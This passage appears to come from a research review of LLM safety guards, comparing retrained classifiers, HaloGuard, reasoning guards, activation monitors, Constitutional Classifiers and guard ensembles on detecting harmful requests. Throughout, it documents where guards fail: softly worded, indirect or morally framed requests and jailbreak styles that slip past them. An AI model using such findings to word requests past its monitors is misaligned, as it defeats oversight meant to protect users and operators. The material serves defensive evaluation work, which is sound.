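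The retraining also changed the guard internally. In the original guard, the harm reading for indirect requests was 0.72 standard deviations lower when Gemma answered the request than when it refused. Retraining on both sides cut this gap to 0.12. The measurement included the training requests, so some of the change may not carry over to new ones.

### Why hard negatives backfired

The retrained guard still flagged 9.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. To reduce these false positives, Karne added 1,350 hard negatives from OR-Bench to the training data. The false positive rate on XSTest fell by only about one percentage point, while recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to 4%, below the original guard's 8%. Average recall on the outside test sets returned to 44%, erasing the gain from retraining.

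OR-Bench's indirect prompts are all labeled "safe", but persuasive requests and many jailbreaks have a similar style, so the guard apparently learned to treat that style as safe. The damage was worse when Karne added OR-Bench to the harmful requests in their original wording, which included few indirect harmful examples to offset OR-Bench's safe ones. Recall on answered indirect requests fell to 4%, and the guard caught none of the persuasive requests.

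In the three-wording version, recall on the main test rose slightly, from 89% to 91%, despite this problem. A developer who tested the guard only on rewordings like those in its training data would have concluded that training on the hard negatives did no harm.

Karne then tried training on harmless requests that contain alarming words, again in all three wordings. When these were the only harmless examples, recall fell to 40%. The guard had no ordinary harmless text to learn from and gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts scores near 1, which forced the threshold up to 0.9995. Training on both kinds of harmless prompts worked better, with recall at 90% and a false positive rate of 6.8% on XSTest.

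The final version added distillation, a penalty for moving away from the original guard's verdicts on harmless examples. For each harmless example, the training loss is

$$-\log p(\text{safe}) + w\sum_k s_k \log\frac{s_k}{t_k}$$

where s and t are the probabilities that the retrained and original guards give to each possible label, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is zero when the two guards agree. If the original guard gave "safe" 0.9 and "unsafe" 0.1, and the retrained one gave each 0.5, the term would be 0.51 with w at 1.

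This version flagged 4.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, about half as many as before the last two changes, and kept recall at 88%. However, the final fix reduced recall on persuasive requests, the material closest to moral appeals, from 36% to 23%. That is still nearly three times the original guard's figure.

The apparent drawbacks of retraining also depend on the threshold. With a threshold that flags only 0.1% of ordinary prompts, the final version caught 60% of the answered indirect requests and flagged none of the XSTest prompts. Both results were better than the original guard's at the 1% setting. On the outside test sets, though, its recall at this stricter threshold was 21%, compared with the original guard's 44%, so an operator who faces many kinds of harmful request could be worse off with the retrained version.

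Results were similar for a second guard, Llama Guard 3. In its final version, recall on answered indirect requests rose from 5% to 90%, but the share of XSTest's safe prompts it flagged also rose, from 1.6% to 13%.

Karne concludes that any style found under only one label can become a shortcut for predicting that label. If that holds for moral language, adding only harmful requests with moral reasons, like the grandson's, to a guard's training data could teach it to block sincere moral questions like the daughter's. The training data would need to include moral reasons with both harmful and harmless requests, so that the two groups differ in what they ask for.

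### Pairs that share a topic and vocabulary

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, applies the same principle to subject matter. HaloGuard is a pair of small open guards that screen only requests. Its developers divided harmful and harmless requests into 2,940 narrow subcategories and had language models write training prompts for each. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary. For arson, both sets of prompts might mention accelerants and ignition points, but the harmless ones concern fire investigation or fire science.

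The pairs only partly balance directness. The developers varied whether a prompt was a direct request, a hypothetical or a role-play, but some sensitive harmless subcategories could appear only as direct requests, while the most serious harmful ones appeared in every form. A guard could learn from this that hypotheticals are unsafe. To reduce this risk, the developers used the same disguises, such as role-play and claimed authority, in both prompts in a pair, and added harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. They don't describe rating how openly each prompt states its aim, so the remaining imbalance is unknown.

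Moral tone gets less attention. Each harmless counterpart takes one of nine angles: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and etymological. None of these covers personal moral questions, so the daughter's question doesn't clearly fit any of them. A separate pool of everyday harmless prompts may include some like hers, but the pairs don't train the guard to distinguish her question from a relative's plan to steal.

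The smaller HaloGuard had an average F1 of 0.909 on seven test sets, compared with 0.870 for PolyGuard, the best competing guard. HaloGuard missed 9.5% of harmful requests and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The comparison doesn't show how much the pairs contributed, because the guards differ in many other ways. HaloGuard's developers also modelled the style of some training prompts on the training portions of Aegis, ToxicChat and WildGuard's data, whose test portions are among the seven test sets.

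HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors and decided that 77% of the missed requests had been wrongly labelled harmful. One such request was to "write a plan for world domination". Correcting these labels would cut the miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. However, the developers judged the labels by HaloGuard's own rules and reviewed only its errors. Wrong labels that HaloGuard matched still counted as successes, so the review was likely to improve its score.

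An early version of HaloGuard also learned a shortcut based on style, treating non-Latin script as a sign of harm, because its developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated the harmless prompts too, which partly fixed the problem. On their multilingual test, the smaller model still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian and Nepali languages and 62.7% of those in Southeast Asian languages. The developers attribute this to having less training data in those languages, so including both harmful and harmless prompts may not be enough if there are too few examples of either.

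Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, varied the format of 1,000 safety cases instead of the wording, presenting them as single prompts, replies, conversations and records of AI agents at work. They trained a small Qwen3Guard to judge all versions of a case alike. Its F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three tests with unfamiliar formats or policies, but fell by 0.35 points on ordinary prompts and replies, so this training apparently doesn't make a guard better at standard prompts. The study did not vary how openly a request stated its aim.

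### Guards that reason or read a policy

A guard that reasons before giving a verdict could consider several readings of an ambiguous request. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) introduces ARBITER, a guard that writes the strongest plausible harmless reading, then the strongest harmful one, and compares them. For the question about loans from an elderly relative, it would first write a reading in which a bank employee is asking, then one in which a fraudster is. ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 seconds for a version without reasoning on the same hardware.

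The gains on standard tests are small. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, compare guards trained on the same data:

| Training data | Test set | F1 without reasoning | F1 of ARBITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | WildGuard | 0.889 | 0.891 |
| WildGuard | Aegis 2.0 | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 | 0.868 | 0.872 |
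| Aegis 2.0 | WildGuard | 0.821 | 0.842 |

These guards differ in more than reasoning, so even the largest gain, about two points, may have another cause. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* made a more controlled comparison by training the same base model with and without written reasoning. The reasoning did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Either guards don't need written reasoning, or the existing tests are too easy to show its benefit. Tests made up mainly of ambiguous requests would help tell which, since an average over ordinary prompts could hide a gain on the few that require interpretation.

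To avoid most of the delay, Islam and colleagues also trained a guard to compress ARBITER's three steps into 32 special tokens that it processes all at once. This guard was 19 times as fast as ARBITER when handling one prompt at a time, with similar F1. It can write an explanation on request, but only after the verdict, so the explanation plays no part in the decision.

*IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains from a guard that reasons about the user's intent. The guard sorts requests into four levels, from completely harmless to completely harmful, and rewrites borderline ones to remove any harmful aim. The largest version had an over-refusal rate of 0.0% and an average F1 of 0.994 on six test sets, compared with 0.779 for the best earlier guard.

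The scoring gives this system an advantage. Shen and colleagues counted over-refusal only when a guard rejected a harmless request outright, so their guard could rewrite harmless requests without being marked wrong. Ordinary guards couldn't rewrite requests. They also trained their guard on data from the same sources as four of the six test sets. In both training and testing, WildGuard judged whether the rewritten requests were safe, but it missed 46% of Karne's indirect harmful requests. The system could therefore have learned to make harmful requests subtler instead of harmless.

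Rewriting is also a problem for sincere moral questions. If the guard removed the secrecy from the daughter's question about her mother's savings, the target model would answer an easier question than the one she asked, perhaps without her knowing.

Among guards that take a written policy as input, gpt-oss-safeguard let through the fewest of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly. It let through 153 with a policy modelled on Llama Guard's categories and 172 with one modelled on WildGuard's. The policy's wording seems to matter somewhat, although this guard's verdicts often change between runs. Its lead over the other guards doesn't show that using a written policy helps, because it also reasons and has 120 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as they do.

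Reasoning might also make a guard more susceptible to moral appeals. A guard like ARBITER has to produce an argument for the harmless reading, and a moral appeal supplies one. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, chat models followed remarks about other people's opinions more often when they reasoned first. However, ARBITER must also produce an argument for the harmful reading, which could protect it. The accuracy tests above don't measure whether reasoning makes a guard more susceptible. A suitable test would run the same guard with and without reasoning on requests with and without a moral appeal.

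### Monitoring the reply as the model writes it

*AERIC* (2026) presents a small monitor that reads the target model's activations while the model writes. It combines three scores at each token: f for signs that harmful text is about to begin, c for signs of a safe or supportive reply, and r for drift towards the unsafe replies seen in training. The running score is

$$m_t = 0.3\,(f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t) + 0.7\,m_{t-1}$$

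where α and β set the weight of the last two signals. The monitor raises an alarm when m crosses a threshold. If the running score is 0.2 and the next token's combined score is 1.0, m rises to 0.44, so a single suspicious token has a limited effect.

The main tests used conversations and advice in which the harm was often implicit, such as a polite reply that gives dangerous advice. The table shows the monitor's AUROC when it reads Qwen3-8B's activations.

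| Monitor | DiaSafety (conversations) | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| WildGuard | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.49 | 0.37 |

AERIC ranked first on both sets, but its confidence intervals overlap those of the streaming Qwen3Guard. It scored 0.71 on DiaSafety, far from a perfect ranking, so implicit harm in conversation remains hard to detect.

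The signal for supportive replies contributed most of the monitor's gain on Harmful Advice. With neither that signal nor the drift score, AUROC was 0.69, and adding the supportive signal raised it to 0.84. As in Karne's retraining, the monitor improved when it learned more about harmless text that resembles harmful text.

AERIC added 2.3% to the time the model took to write an answer, compared with 79% for the streaming Qwen3Guard and 217% for a version of WildGuard that rechecked the text every eight tokens.

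*AERIC* also reports that its monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64% of HarmBench requests, compared with 11% for the streaming Qwen3Guard. This comparison is less informative, partly because AERIC's threshold allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe replies in its calibration data, while the other guards used their default settings. An alarm also counted whether or not the reply would have been harmful, and most of AERIC's alarms came within the first eight tokens. Some may therefore have interrupted refusals, which would fit Mishra and colleagues' finding that monitors often track the model's own decision to refuse.

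Anthropic has moved from checking requests and replies separately to checking them together. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for requests and another for replies. Anthropic trained both on examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, a method that HaloGuard's developers later adapted. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes classifiers that evaluate each reply in the context of the request, with a first stage that uses little compute and a stronger second stage. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations resisted jailbreaks nearly as well as separate classifiers when each system was set to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary WildChat traffic.

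Judging the whole exchange should help when a vague request gets openly harmful instructions in response, but it can't settle every ambiguous case. For example, a list of excuses for needing a loan that an elderly relative would believe looks the same whoever asked for it. Anthropic designed these classifiers to defend against jailbreaks, and the published comparison doesn't cover everyday wrongdoing or moral appeals.

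### Combining several guards

Karne found that combining the four guards, two probes and Latent Guard caught fewer requests than the best of them did alone. The combination blocked a request if any of the seven flagged it. With the joint false positive rate held to 1%, it let through 184 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, while gpt-oss-safeguard, the best single one, let through 153.

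The combination did worse because false positives add up. If each guard flags 1% of harmless prompts and they flag different ones, two together flag 2%. To stay at 1%, both need stricter thresholds for flagging, so each misses more harmful requests. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 108 requests when each kept its own threshold, but flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116 when its threshold was loosened to flag the same 1.8%, so adding WildGuard helped little.

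Karne attributes the poor results to guards missing the same requests, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss more together than they would have if their errors were unrelated. The excess was small, however. At a joint false positive rate of 1%, the best pair let through 163 requests, compared with a predicted 149 for unrelated errors. Even 149 would barely improve on the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard let through alone. Most of the problem is therefore that every guard misses many of these requests and, when paired, has to flag fewer requests to keep the joint false positive rate at 1%.

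Averaging the guards' scores avoids some of these false alarms, because one guard alone no longer decides the verdict. Averaging reduced the best pair's leaks to 133, but no other pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging with a weak guard, such as Llama Guard 3, lowered the scores of requests that the stronger guard would have caught.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a more favorable account of combining a probe with a separate classifier, reporting that such pairs make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do. Karne's figures weakly support this. Pairs of text guards let through an average of 5% more requests than they would if their errors were unrelated, compared with 3% for a text guard and a monitor that reads activations. Both studies' findings could still hold for their own systems, since Anthropic tested jailbreaks against classifiers that also process the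 reply.

Routing is an alternative to running every guard on every request. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a router to send each conversation to one or more of five specialist guards, such as one for cybersecurity and one for non-violent misconduct. On data from the same sources as the training set, the best version scored an F1 of 0.915 for detecting unsafe content, compared with 0.914 for the best single guard trained on that data. Retraining made far more difference than routing, since the 8B Qwen3Guard scored 0.802 before retraining.

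Routing helped more with identifying the type of harm in data from new sources, where the F1 pooled across categories was 0.46 for the best single guard and 0.53 with routing. That could help an operator who sets different thresholds for fraud and weapons. But the router can also classify a request as harmless and send it to no specialist guard, so an indirect request for help with fraud may never reach one that might have recognised it.
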